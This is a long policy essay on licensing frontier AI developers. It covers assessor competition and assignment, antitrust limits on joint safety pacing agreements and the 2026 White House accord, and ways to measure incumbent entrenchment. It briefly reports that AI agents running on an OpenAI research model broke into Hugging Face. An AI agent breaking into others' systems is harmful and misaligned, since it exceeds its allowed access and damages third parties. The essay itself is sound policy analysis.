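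Each IVO should publish how long clients wait for an assessment to begin, as amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, proposes. Congress could then see a shortage early, and a challenger could see whether it was waiting longer than an incumbent. Each IVO would have so few clients that rivals could use current figures to infer release dates, so it should publish them some months late. A developer that has applied to every IVO and is still waiting should owe no penalty.

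The newsletter also suggests letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another. Without this, changing assessors could mean repeating a year of work, and an IVO could raise its fees on a client that was stuck with it. But easy switching also helps a developer escape a strict assessor. American public companies face the same temptation, and when they change auditors they must disclose recent disagreements with the old one. A developer should likewise have to give the Under Secretary its reasons for switching, and the old IVO should be able to respond. The new IVO should repeat a sample of the tests so that it doesn't carry over the old one's mistakes.

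IVOs would have to describe each deficiency in their reports and recommend a correction. The bill doesn't require an IVO to explain why it turned a client away, or the Under Secretary to tell a rejected IVO applicant what would satisfy the criteria. Both should provide this information in writing.

A licensing agency that must give reasons for its decisions also needs a deadline for making them, as Egan-Jones's recent experience shows. The company asked the SEC on October 7, 2025 to let it rate asset-backed and government securities again, according to its March 2026 press release. The SEC declined ten months later, on August 12, 2026. The SEC had grounds for caution because it had barred the company from both categories in 2013 for misstatements in an earlier application. An AI assessor waiting that long for a first license would have to keep paying its specialists or lose them to a developer.

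### Assigning assessors instead of letting developers choose

If the authority assigned assessors, a developer couldn't shop for a lenient one. In the earlier example, the chance of the flawed plan passing would stay at 10 percent however many IVOs there were, so the authority could license more of them without encouraging leniency.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and their readings were spot-checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment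 changed several things at once, it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Spot checks are also much easier to do on a plant's emissions than on an AI developer's safety practices.

The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law mainly called for a study. The SEC reported on the idea in 2012 and never adopted it.

The authority could assign each AI developer an IVO for three years, drawn at random from those with spare capacity and no conflict of interest. It should also set the fees, because an assigned IVO would face no price competition. If officials chose the IVO themselves, they might send the harshest one to a company they disfavored. Assignment also helps newcomers when IVOs are scarce, because incumbents can't outbid them.

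### Private verifiers or government examiners

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, wants assessors to compete. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in a Fathom statement that rules written now would become outdated as the technology changed. Under the FRONTIER Act, competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the license of any whose work failed in practice. Fathom accepts no corporate donations, but it has a stake in the model's success.

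Credit ratings partly support this case. Congress barred the SEC from regulating rating methods, which protects unusual approaches but leaves officials unable to correct bad ones. The FRONTIER Act gives officials power over methods, but they could use it to approve only similar plans. Several IVOs running the same tests would then all miss the same flaw.

It is harder to hold assessors accountable for results when the worst results are rare. If a lax assessor raised a client's yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, it would take 500 years on average for a catastrophe to expose the assessor. Officials would have to test assessors directly, for instance by having a second IVO repeat some of the work, which the bill allows.

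Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone aren't enough, according to amuse on X. Government examiners don't depend on a client's fees, and a developer can't shop for a lenient one. They can also use classified information about weapons that a private firm may never see. But they can create the same queue, with no other assessors for developers to turn to, and a White House that dislikes a company can pressure them.

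The two approaches could be combined, with government testers checking the few abilities that require classified knowledge to assess and IVOs following the daily work inside each company. The public team should also assess any developer that cannot find an IVO within, say, 60 days. A team of 20 people at $330,000 each would cost $6.6 million a year, which a challenger could pay much more easily than the $365 million in penalties. The government would still have to hire the 20 people. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* suggests a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding, which could train specialists as well as employ them.

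## Stopping licensed developers from bargaining as a bloc

An assessor examines one developer at a time, so even an honest assessor wouldn't notice an agreement among several developers. Licensed firms could negotiate as a group with the government, their customers or their suppliers, while the licensing requirement kept out newcomers who might undercut them.

In collective bargaining, the members of a group negotiate terms together. Workers may do this because Congress exempted unions from antitrust law. AI companies have no such exemption, so whether they may legally act together depends on what they agree on and whom they are dealing with.

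### What competitors may negotiate together

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law doesn't forbid competitors to seek government action together, even if they mean to hurt a rival. Truckers had sued a group of eastern railroads that ran a publicity campaign against them in the 1950s and persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks.

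*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the antitrust exemption for joint lobbying to the lobbying of executive officials. A miners' union and the large coal companies had allegedly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to make firms selling coal to a federal power agency pay a minimum wage that small mines struggled to afford. Under this Noerr-Pennington doctrine, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may jointly ask Congress for any threshold or audit rule they like, and only legislators can turn them down.

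The legal protection for joint lobbying does not cover every way of applying pressure. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people at public expense in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, and the city agreed within about two weeks. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that the boycott was illegal price fixing, even though the lawyers wanted legislation and their pay was low. AI companies that jointly stopped selling to federal agencies until the government paid more would be in the same legal position.

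Competitors may not agree on the prices they charge customers, and the ban can extend to other contract terms. In *Paramount Famous Lasky v. United States* (1930), film distributors controlling about 60 percent of the market had agreed to use one standard contract and to deal with no theater that refused it. The Supreme Court held this illegal. If three licensed developers agreed to insist on the same limit to their liability, they would risk the same result.

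Buyers can also form a cartel, so suppliers and staff need protection too. A few startups that pool their orders for computing power may get a discount without harming anyone, and courts usually allow this. But if all the frontier developers agreed on what to pay publishers for training data, the publishers would have nowhere else to sell it. Companies also may not agree to avoid recruiting one another's employees. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Google, Apple, Intel and three others of making such an agreement about their engineers, and they settled. Four of them later paid the engineers $415 million. Four companies that sat together on a licensing board would have many chances to make a similar agreement, perhaps in the form of a rule that safety staff must not take secrets to a competitor.

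### A suggested price that nobody would undercut

In 1971 Lewis and Ruth Goldfarb were buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia, and needed someone to check the seller's title, which only a member of the Virginia State Bar could legally do. The first lawyer they asked quoted 1 percent of the property's value, the fee in the county bar association's published schedule. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less.

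The county association called its fee schedule advisory and had no power to punish anyone. But the State Bar did, and it had issued an opinion that a lawyer who habitually charged less than the schedule to attract business was presumed guilty of misconduct. It had never disciplined anyone for this.

In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that lawyers' minimum fee schedules were price fixing. The Court rejected the lawyers' argument that Congress had never meant antitrust law to cover learned professions. The State Bar's status as a state agency didn't protect it either, because Virginia had never required the schedules.

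Few lawyers would have followed an advisory fee schedule if clients could have hired an unlicensed competitor. Because lawyers needed a license, the Goldfarbs had to choose among people who all had the same price list and the same reason to fear the disciplinary body. An AI licensing body could produce this result without revoking any licenses, by recommending a minimum charge for screening customers who want help with biology and remarking that cheaper screening suggests carelessness.

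### Safety as a reason not to compete

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its roughly 69,000 members from bidding against one another on price. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation and qualifications before discussing the fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could start again with another engineer but could never compare two bids.

The Justice Department sued the Society in 1972. The Society admitted the ban and defended it on safety grounds. It argued that engineers who had to bid low would spend less time on each design and specify cheaper methods, and that the public would have to use the resulting buildings and bridges.

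In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court declined to consider whether price competition among engineers would endanger the public. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress had decided in favor of competition, so a court may ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, but not whether competition is good for that industry. He added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", because so many things can cause serious harm. The Court did not rule out professional rules that help competition work.

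A pacing agreement is a commitment among competing developers to slow or time the development of more capable models. Supporters usually argue that companies afraid of being overtaken will skimp on testing, so they should agree not to race. The engineers made the same argument about bridges. Pointing to the scale of the danger may not help, since the Court's reasoning didn't depend on how many people a bad bridge might kill. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court again refused to excuse a restraint because it served important social goals.

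A more promising defense is that a safety standard can improve competition. Customers can't easily see how well a developer tests its models, and a common test would let them compare developers. A federal appeals court took a similar view of certification in *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), where a manufacturer complained that an industry body had been slow to certify its oil-well equipment. The manufacturer lost because buyers remained free to use uncertified equipment.

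Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se" and hear no justification for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight, a law firm, says that the choice between the two decides the outcome for pacing agreements. That is probably too simple, because the engineers' safety defense failed under the rule of reason too. A pacing agreement that escaped per se treatment would still need a benefit to competition.

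Amodei's September essay suggested several kinds of agreement. Companies could set checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before further development or release. They could also limit training compute, the kind of training runs they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. The law would treat these differently:

| What the developers do | Probable position under American antitrust law |
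|---|---|
| Each decides alone to slow down | Lawful, since there is no agreement |
| They share technical details of an attack | Lawful if they leave out prices and plans |
| They pay for safety research together but keep separate schedules | Probably lawful |
| They publish a common test, and anyone may ignore the result | Probably lawful if rivals can take the test on equal terms |
| They promise not to release a model until it passes | Uncertain; depends on whether the test helps customers or mainly delays products |
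| They agree on a compute limit or a release date | Probably unlawful, whatever the reason |

A developer can pause without its competitors' agreement, as in the first row. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But OpenAI had just had an embarrassing accident, and a company that hadn't would find it harder to justify giving up its lead.

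### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's help, possibly "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". On the same day, September 12, Altman and Elon Musk joined his call to slow down.

Reports differ on how broad an antitrust exemption the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver that would let developers cooperate on safety measures. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on October 7 that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Because a waiver for exchanging safety information is very different from one for limiting output, a legislator should ask to see the proposed text before taking a side.

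Earlier in the year, before the public argument began, some senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for the companies in the defense policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so a clause in it can become law with much less debate than a separate bill would get.

Antitrust officials have been unenthusiastic about antitrust exemptions for AI developers. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to the legal analysis site Mondaq. A moat is a lasting barrier against competitors. Ferguson is a Republican appointee, and his party mostly wants light regulation of AI. Lina Khan, his Democratic predecessor, reached a similar view. She thinks that existing laws already deal with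 dangerous and untested products, and that AI companies have no exemption from them.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine cooperation on security needs no exemption because it is already legal. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, invited any frontier lab with a specific worry to come and talk about it. None of the four ruled out safety cooperation, but they doubted that the companies needed a new law to do it.

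On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts it did not name. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted the agencies to explain what current law allows. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected even to guidance that weighed safety against lost competition, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids the comparison. The Chamber chose the experts, so their views are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

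### The routes that already exist

A company can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Answers usually take months, but in March 2020 both agencies promised them within seven days for projects responding to the pandemic. They could make the same promise for AI safety projects.

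Woodward pointed to another model, the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity. In it, the agencies told companies that sharing technical information about attacks, such as the signature of a piece of malware, was unlikely to break the law. Congress went further and exempted such sharing in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act also listed what it did not permit, including exchanges of prices, customer lists and information about future competitive plans. An AI statute could copy that list almost unchanged.

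The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, but it does not cover an agreement to do less research. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government, anyone who sues them successfully recovers only actual damages instead of three times that amount. Since 2004 the law has also covered organizations that write standards through an open and balanced process, but not the companies taking part. It might therefore protect the planned Standards Authority but not Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

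Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is less familiar but comes closer to what Amodei wants. It gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary, government-sponsored agreement. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Officials run the meetings and keep a transcript. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries. However, Congress designed the section to increase the supply of things the country needs, so using it to hold back a product would stretch its purpose.

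Letters and policy statements bind only the agency that issues them. According to Mondaq, judges may find such guidance persuasive, but a state attorney general or an aggrieved customer can still sue. The risk of a lawsuit is greater for an arrangement among the largest companies in the industry than for one among small firms.

### The case for an exemption, and the case against it

The best argument for an exemption is that a company that would gladly slow down with its rivals can't afford to do so alone. Suppose two labs are each considering a three-month delay for more testing. If only one delays, it loses $3 billion in sales to the other. If both delay, each loses $0.5 billion. Each delay also reduces the expected damage from accidents by $5 billion, of which each lab would itself have paid $0.4 billion. The table shows the first lab's gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with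 neither delaying:

| | The other lab delays | The other lab does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| The first lab delays | +0.3 | −2.6 |
| The first lab does not delay | +3.4 | 0 |

Each lab is better off not delaying, whatever the other does. Both would gain from a contract to delay, and outsiders would gain far more. If customers lost $2 billion by waiting, society would still gain $7 billion overall. Antitrust law forbids the contract, and a letter from the Justice Department cannot stop a customer from suing over it.

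Other countries allow some contracts of this kind. Australia's competition authority can authorize an otherwise illegal agreement if the public benefit outweighs the harm. In March 2020 it took only days to let supermarkets coordinate on keeping shelves stocked, though not on retail prices.

The best argument against an exemption uses the same table. Suppose the delay does nothing for safety but saves each lab $0.8 billion in training costs, because neither has to keep up with the other. If both delay, each still gains $0.3 billion. Customers still lose $2 billion, and society is $1.4 billion worse off. The labs would sign in both cases, so officials cannot infer from their eagerness to sign whether the delay makes anyone safer.

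In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies did not fix prices, but they had the technology to do better and agreed not to use it fully. American carmakers settled a similar case over smog controls in 1969, without admitting guilt. An agreement among AI companies to do no more safety testing than their license required would be harmful in the same way, and an American antitrust exemption would not protect them in Europe.

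To approve a slowdown, someone outside the companies has to judge whether it reduces danger. If officials can make that judgment, they can usually impose the delay by law, which also binds companies that refuse to sign, and firms that obey a legal limit aren't conspiring. This seems to me the central point in the dispute, and it favors the skeptics of an exemption as long as the government can act. The case for an exemption is stronger when a danger is urgent and Congress is slow, but that calls for temporary permission for one specified agreement, not a general exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The table suggests why nobody can be sure that it is one.

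### The White House accord as a collective bargain

On September 29, 2026, six companies reached an agreement with the government without any exemption. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.)

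Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. Competitors don't usually make such promises jointly to a president, which raises the question of what each side received.

The government got public commitments, and the companies got milder rules than Anthropic and OpenAI had just requested. The Cato Institute points out that the FTC might be able to punish a company that broke its commitments, since it can act against firms that mislead the public. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Trump has also ruled out federal regulation of AI.

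AI Central, a newsletter that regards the labs' safety campaign as regulatory capture, argues that the main benefit to the signers will come later. The signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress does so, six companies will have drafted the rules and complied with them before anyone else. The newsletter says that every signer already had all four layers. That is hard to verify, but companies of that size can easily add them.

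The cost to a challenger would depend on how Congress codified the accord's terms. A ten-person monitoring team at $330,000 per person would cost $3.3 million a year, almost 7 percent of the budget of a company spending $50 million a year on AI. A spending threshold would exempt such companies, but legislators may treat the accord as a finished compromise and copy it without adding a threshold.

The accord's text poses little antitrust risk. The signers wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and the quoted passages contain no limit on prices, training or release dates. The promise to meet regularly is riskier. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' plan to "establish standards and best practices" at these meetings, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes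 that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so the companies will have to settle such details among themselves. Antitrust law protects lobbying the president, but that protection doesn't extend to private standard-setting. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court denied it to a steel conduit maker that had helped pack a private standards association's meeting with voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code.

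Trump's signature doesn't change that. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price and said that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity, because the companies hadn't used the formal procedure Congress had set for getting it.

The companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed on dates. Besides hiring auditors and trying to convene board committees, they will form their internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each will have what a White House statement quoted by Reuters calls "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the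 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These dates don't harm competition, because a common deadline for a minimum precaution stops nobody from doing more or acting sooner. More worryingly, the signers agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same statement. Microsoft helped found the Forum but didn't sign the accord, although its chief executive attended the September meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Smaller developers had no part in either agreement, so the future standards could take shape in a private association before most of the companies they might bind have seen a draft.

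Ferguson attended the December meeting as a vice chairman of the task force. By then, according to AI Central, the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they contain and disclose incidents. An official who suspects the companies of trying to keep out competitors is useful at these meetings. But Ferguson was also there to make the president's accord work while his agency investigated some of its signers, so he and the companies each had something to offer the other. Nothing suggests that they traded favors. Newcomers would find it easier to trust the arrangement if the competition official at these meetings had no other role there.

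### Rules for joint work among licensed developers

A licensing statute should let developers cooperate on attacks and accidents, and should require specific permission for any agreement to slow down. A drafter could start from this:

> Developers may exchange technical descriptions of attacks, dangerous model behavior and defenses. They may not exchange prices, costs, customer lists, planned computing power, training schedules or release dates. Developers may agree to limit training or delay a release only if the Attorney General publishes the agreement and finds in writing that it reduces a stated danger, that no developer could reduce that danger alone, and that no less restrictive agreement would reduce it. This approval expires after 90 days. No court may award damages for conduct that the approval covers. No agreement may require a developer to refuse to buy from, sell to or hire from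 anyone.

Safety information sometimes reveals a developer's plans. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, so Google and Anthropic would have learned something about OpenAI's next product from a full description of the incident. Developers should send the full account to the government, which can remove details about the model and pass on the method of attack to other developers. Schedules under an approved slowdown should go only to the government.

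A government lawyer should attend every joint meeting, keep a transcript, and have the power to end any discussion that turns to the companies' plans. The lawyer should come from the Antitrust Division and have no responsibility for AI policy. As the oil companies learned, an official's presence isn't permission. The statute should say so plainly, because companies may otherwise take the lawyer's silence as approval.

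Any developer willing to follow the same rules should be able to join the group, whatever its size, and should pay in proportion to its spending. The group should also share safety information with outside companies that might be attacked. A group open only to frontier developers would have left out Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in.

The 90-day limit matters because a slowdown that binds only the leaders gives others time to catch up. If open developers trail by four months, a three-month pause by the leaders could cut the gap to one. That would help competition, and a leader's willingness to accept it is some evidence of sincerity. But as the gap closed, the leaders would have more and more reason to extend the pause to their challengers. A newcomer that spends $20 million a month and has nothing to sell would lose $60 million over a 90-day pause, so the approval should bind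 only the companies that signed. If officials believe challengers are dangerous too, they should use an emergency order, which a challenger can contest.

A group refusal to deal would be the most effective way to force a challenger to accept the group's standards. Nvidia signed the accord, and it sells chips to other signers and to their rivals. Google rents out computing power. If these companies agreed to supply only developers that had accepted the standards, they would in effect be running a licensing system without criteria, deadlines or appeals.

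Companies may also have a sympathetic reason for such a boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that their objection to copying didn't justify the boycott. AI developers have a similar complaint about rivals that train on their models' answers. Under the clause above, Anthropic could still cut off a customer it caught copying Claude and warn others about the customer's technique, but OpenAI and Google would each have to decide independently whether to keep that customer.

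## Measuring whether a scheme is entrenching incumbents

Officials should start keeping records before a scheme begins, because they can't reconstruct most of them later. A government lawyer who sits in on joint meetings can stop developers from discussing release dates, but slow licensing and overpriced audits show up only in records that officials have kept for years. The UK government's *Part 2 guidelines* on competition assessment also start by identifying the affected market and establishing a baseline. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could establish that baseline in the year between enactment and the first filings.

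### What to record from the first day

The licensing body should log every application with its date, the applicant's revenue and AI spending, and the outcome. It should count withdrawals as well as refusals, because an official can keep the refusal rate at zero by privately warning applicants that they will fail, so that they withdraw first.

Waiting times can mislead in a similar way. Suppose five newcomers apply. The office approves two of them, after 25 and 35 days, and the other three are still waiting after 200 days. The median wait is 30 days for decided cases but at least 200 days for all five applicants. The office should include pending cases in its figures. It should also count the days when it pauses its deadline to ask for missing information, since applicants still have to pay their engineers during the pause.

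Reviewers should measure compliance cost as a share of each developer's AI spending and focus on the smallest developer the scheme covers. An industry average would fall whenever the largest companies spent more on AI, even if nothing improved for a newcomer. Developers have a reason to exaggerate their compliance costs, for example by counting security work they would have done anyway. Fees and assessors' invoices are harder to inflate, so reviewers should give them the most weight.

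Officials should count the new firms that reach the threshold each year and the firms approaching it, such as those that have spent a third of the threshold amount. If six firms are approaching the threshold and none reaches it for years, either something near the threshold is stopping them or they are choosing to stay below it. If no firms are approaching it, the obstacle arises before the licensing stage.

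The release gap is the time between the leader's release of a model and a follower's release of one that scores as well on the same tests. If the gap grows from four months to seven, the follower may have been short of chips or may have faced a longer licensing review, and the licensing body's records of review dates can help show which. If the body took one month to review the leader's model and four months to review the follower's, the difference in review times accounts for the whole increase.

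### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. The index is close to zero in a market with many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market.

Suppose three licensed assessors have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the work. The index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. With five equal assessors it is 5 × 400 = 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same index, which is 2.6 in the first market and 5 in the second.

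According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American antitrust agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated if its index is between 1,000 and 1,800 points, and highly concentrated if it is above 1,800. They presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is likely to increase market power if it raises the index by more than 100 points.

These levels are a poor warning sign for the market in AI assessors. Five equal assessors would count as highly concentrated, and it would take six to bring the index below 1,800. The index also changes sharply when there are few customers. Suppose five assessors each have one client, all the clients are developers of the same size, and one developer switches to another's assessor. The shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, and the index rises from 2,000 to 2,800. That rise, caused by one contract, is eight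 times the increase that worries the agencies in a merger.

For AI developers, the index depends on which firms count as part of the market. If three licensed companies have 40, 35 and 25 percent of the licensed market, the index is 3,450. If five open-weight developers outside the scheme each have 5 percent of all use, and the licensed companies split the rest in the same proportions, the index is about 2,070. Officials should publish both figures and settle the market definitions before the scheme begins. Otherwise each side will choose the definition that supports its case.

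The index also does not reflect changes in rank. If the assessors with 50 and 20 percent swapped places, the index would stay at 3,800, although a small firm would have overtaken the leader. A report should therefore list each firm's share as well.

### Separating the scheme from rising training costs

Training a frontier model may become so expensive that fewer firms enter even without a license. A reviewer who only compared entry before and after an AI licensing scheme began would then attribute the whole decline to the license. The study of new American banks after 2008 avoided this mistake by predicting how many would have opened under the old rules. The reviewer could try to use training costs to predict entry without the license, but would have only a few years of data on a handful of firms.

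A better method is to compare firms just below and just above a law's spending threshold, because rising costs affect both groups. Suppose that before the law takes effect, both groups release models nine months behind the leader. Two years later, the gap is ten months for firms below the threshold and 13 for those above. The first group's extra month is probably due to costs or other common causes. The second group's gap grew by four months, so the law's estimated effect is the remaining three.

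This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. If companies slow down to stay below the threshold, the law is affecting them too, and the comparison will probably understate its effect.

Comparing the number of developers in different states would reveal little about entrenchment, because one state's law can apply to developers in another. For example, a developer in Utah that serves customers in New York can fall under New York's law. Utah might otherwise be a natural comparison, because it considered a bill with the same 10^26 threshold. That bill died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

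Federal law could remove even this comparison. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block the state laws. Under Trahan's November outline, states could still differ, but all would be under a scheme.

Comparing countries is cleaner, because a model costs the same to train wherever its developer releases it, so training costs can't explain why it launches later in one place than another. Google opened its chatbot Bard in more than 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the European Union until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator raised questions. A reviewer could collect such launch dates for every developer and check whether small developers wait longer than large ones, or never launch, where the rules are stricter. This method would miss any effect on firms that gave up before they had a model.

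### Why a few firms give weak statistics

Suppose one new firm a year has reached the frontier on average, and then none does in the two years after licensing begins. If entries are independent and the underlying rate hasn't changed, the chance of this is e⁻², or about 14 percent. After three years without a new entrant, the chance is about 5 percent, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

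A license that halves the rate at which new firms enter is much harder to detect than one that stops entry altogether. Even if officials knew the earlier rate exactly, they would need about 20 years of records for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and the industry would be very different by then.

Refusals have the same problem. A body that refuses three of four newcomers and one of four incumbents may not be biased against newcomers. If it had refused four of the eight applicants at random, it would have refused at least three newcomers about 24 percent of the time.

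A reviewer who waits for statistical significance would therefore detect entrenchment only after the damage was done. It is better to read the file on every refusal and withdrawal, interview firms that stopped short of applying, and ask investors which companies they declined to fund because of the license. Investors may blame the license for decisions they would have made anyway, but a reviewer can check some of their accounts against dated documents. The licensing body could also assign applications to examiners at random, so that differences in how long examiners take reflect the examiners rather than the applicants.

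### Reviewing a license before it exists

The best time to look for barriers to entry is before a law passes. The *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017) from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gives governments a checklist for screening proposed and existing rules. It covers limits on the number or range of suppliers, on their ability to compete, on their incentive to compete, and on customers' choices and information. If the screening raises a significant concern, officials carry out a full assessment and look for a less restrictive way to reach the same goal. The OECD says officials without training in economics can use the toolkit, and advises using it well before a rule is nearly final.

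The British checklist adds a question about suppliers' ability or incentive to introduce new technologies, products or business models. This question is the most useful one for AI, because a license that requires today's safety tests could pass the other four questions and still block a new method.

The OECD estimated that the changes recommended in one large 2013 project would bring gains of about €5.2 billion. It was assessing its own method, and mature industries with old rules probably offer easier gains than AI does. A reviewer using the OECD's checklist would quickly spot a cap on the number of licenses or an exemption for existing firms. The reviewer would be less likely to catch a clause that looks neutral, such as the FRONTIER Act's duty to refile after a change of ownership, without working through how it affects a startup raising money.

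Some American states conduct "sunrise reviews" of proposed occupational licenses. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues to overturn licensing laws, analyzed nearly 500 of these reviews and found that about 80 percent declined to recommend a license. Legislators then enacted licensing twice as often as the reviews had recommended, according to the Show-Me Institute's *"Sunrise" Study Questions Legitimacy of Occupational Licenses*. The Institute for Justice has an interest in these findings, but state governments conducted the reviews. The findings suggest that legislators will ignore an advance review unless it has some power to delay a bill.

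### What happens to reviews afterwards

The FRONTIER Act would require several regular reviews, but none would assess whether the law is keeping out developers. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year and update them as needed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, would report every year on IVOs, the bill's licensed assessors. It would cover how many there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others from entering, and how independent they are of the AI industry. These are good topics, and the GAO has no stake in the findings. But the first report would describe a market that had barely opened, because it would be due a year after enactment, while developers need not hire an IVO until a year after the first one with spare capacity gets its license.

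Every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds and publish a decision, with reasons, on whether to raise them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider danger, training costs, inflation and the effect on the companies covered, but not how many firms have stopped just short of a threshold. The Under Secretary would also be running the scheme under review. Congress could fix both problems by adding developers to the GAO's report and having the GAO publish its findings before the Under Secretary decides.

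The bill has no expiry date. From the 1970s onwards, many American states passed sunset laws, which require periodic reviews of licensing boards and end a board unless the legislature renews it. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched 40 years of records and found only eight occupations that a state had stopped licensing. Courts ended two of those licenses. Several of the occupations were tiny. Virginia had four licensed naturopaths when it stopped, and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers. In four of the eight cases, there were soon attempts to bring the license back.

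About 36 states passed sunset laws, and about half later repealed or suspended them. Reviewers rarely recommended ending a license, and legislatures usually ignored them when they did. Hawaii's auditor recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times, and the legislature kept both licenses each time. A Nevada subcommittee reviewed 23 licensing boards and recommended eliminating one, for homeopathic medicine, according to a presentation to the Idaho Legislature. Some states kept the law but lost the means to apply it. Connecticut suspended its reviews in 1983, reinstated them in 1998 and closed the office that did them in 2017, according to *Regulatory Administration and Governance*, a list by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators.

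Thornton and Timmons attribute the persistence of licensing to lobbying by licensed workers, the time reviews take, and boards' fee income. They also describe a ratchet effect. When a license begins, existing workers are usually exempt from its training requirements, so wages rise only as they retire. When it ends, newcomers arrive and wages can fall at once. License holders will therefore fight harder to keep a license than they did to get it. AI companies would have the same reason to fight if they had sold shares at prices that reflected a protected market.

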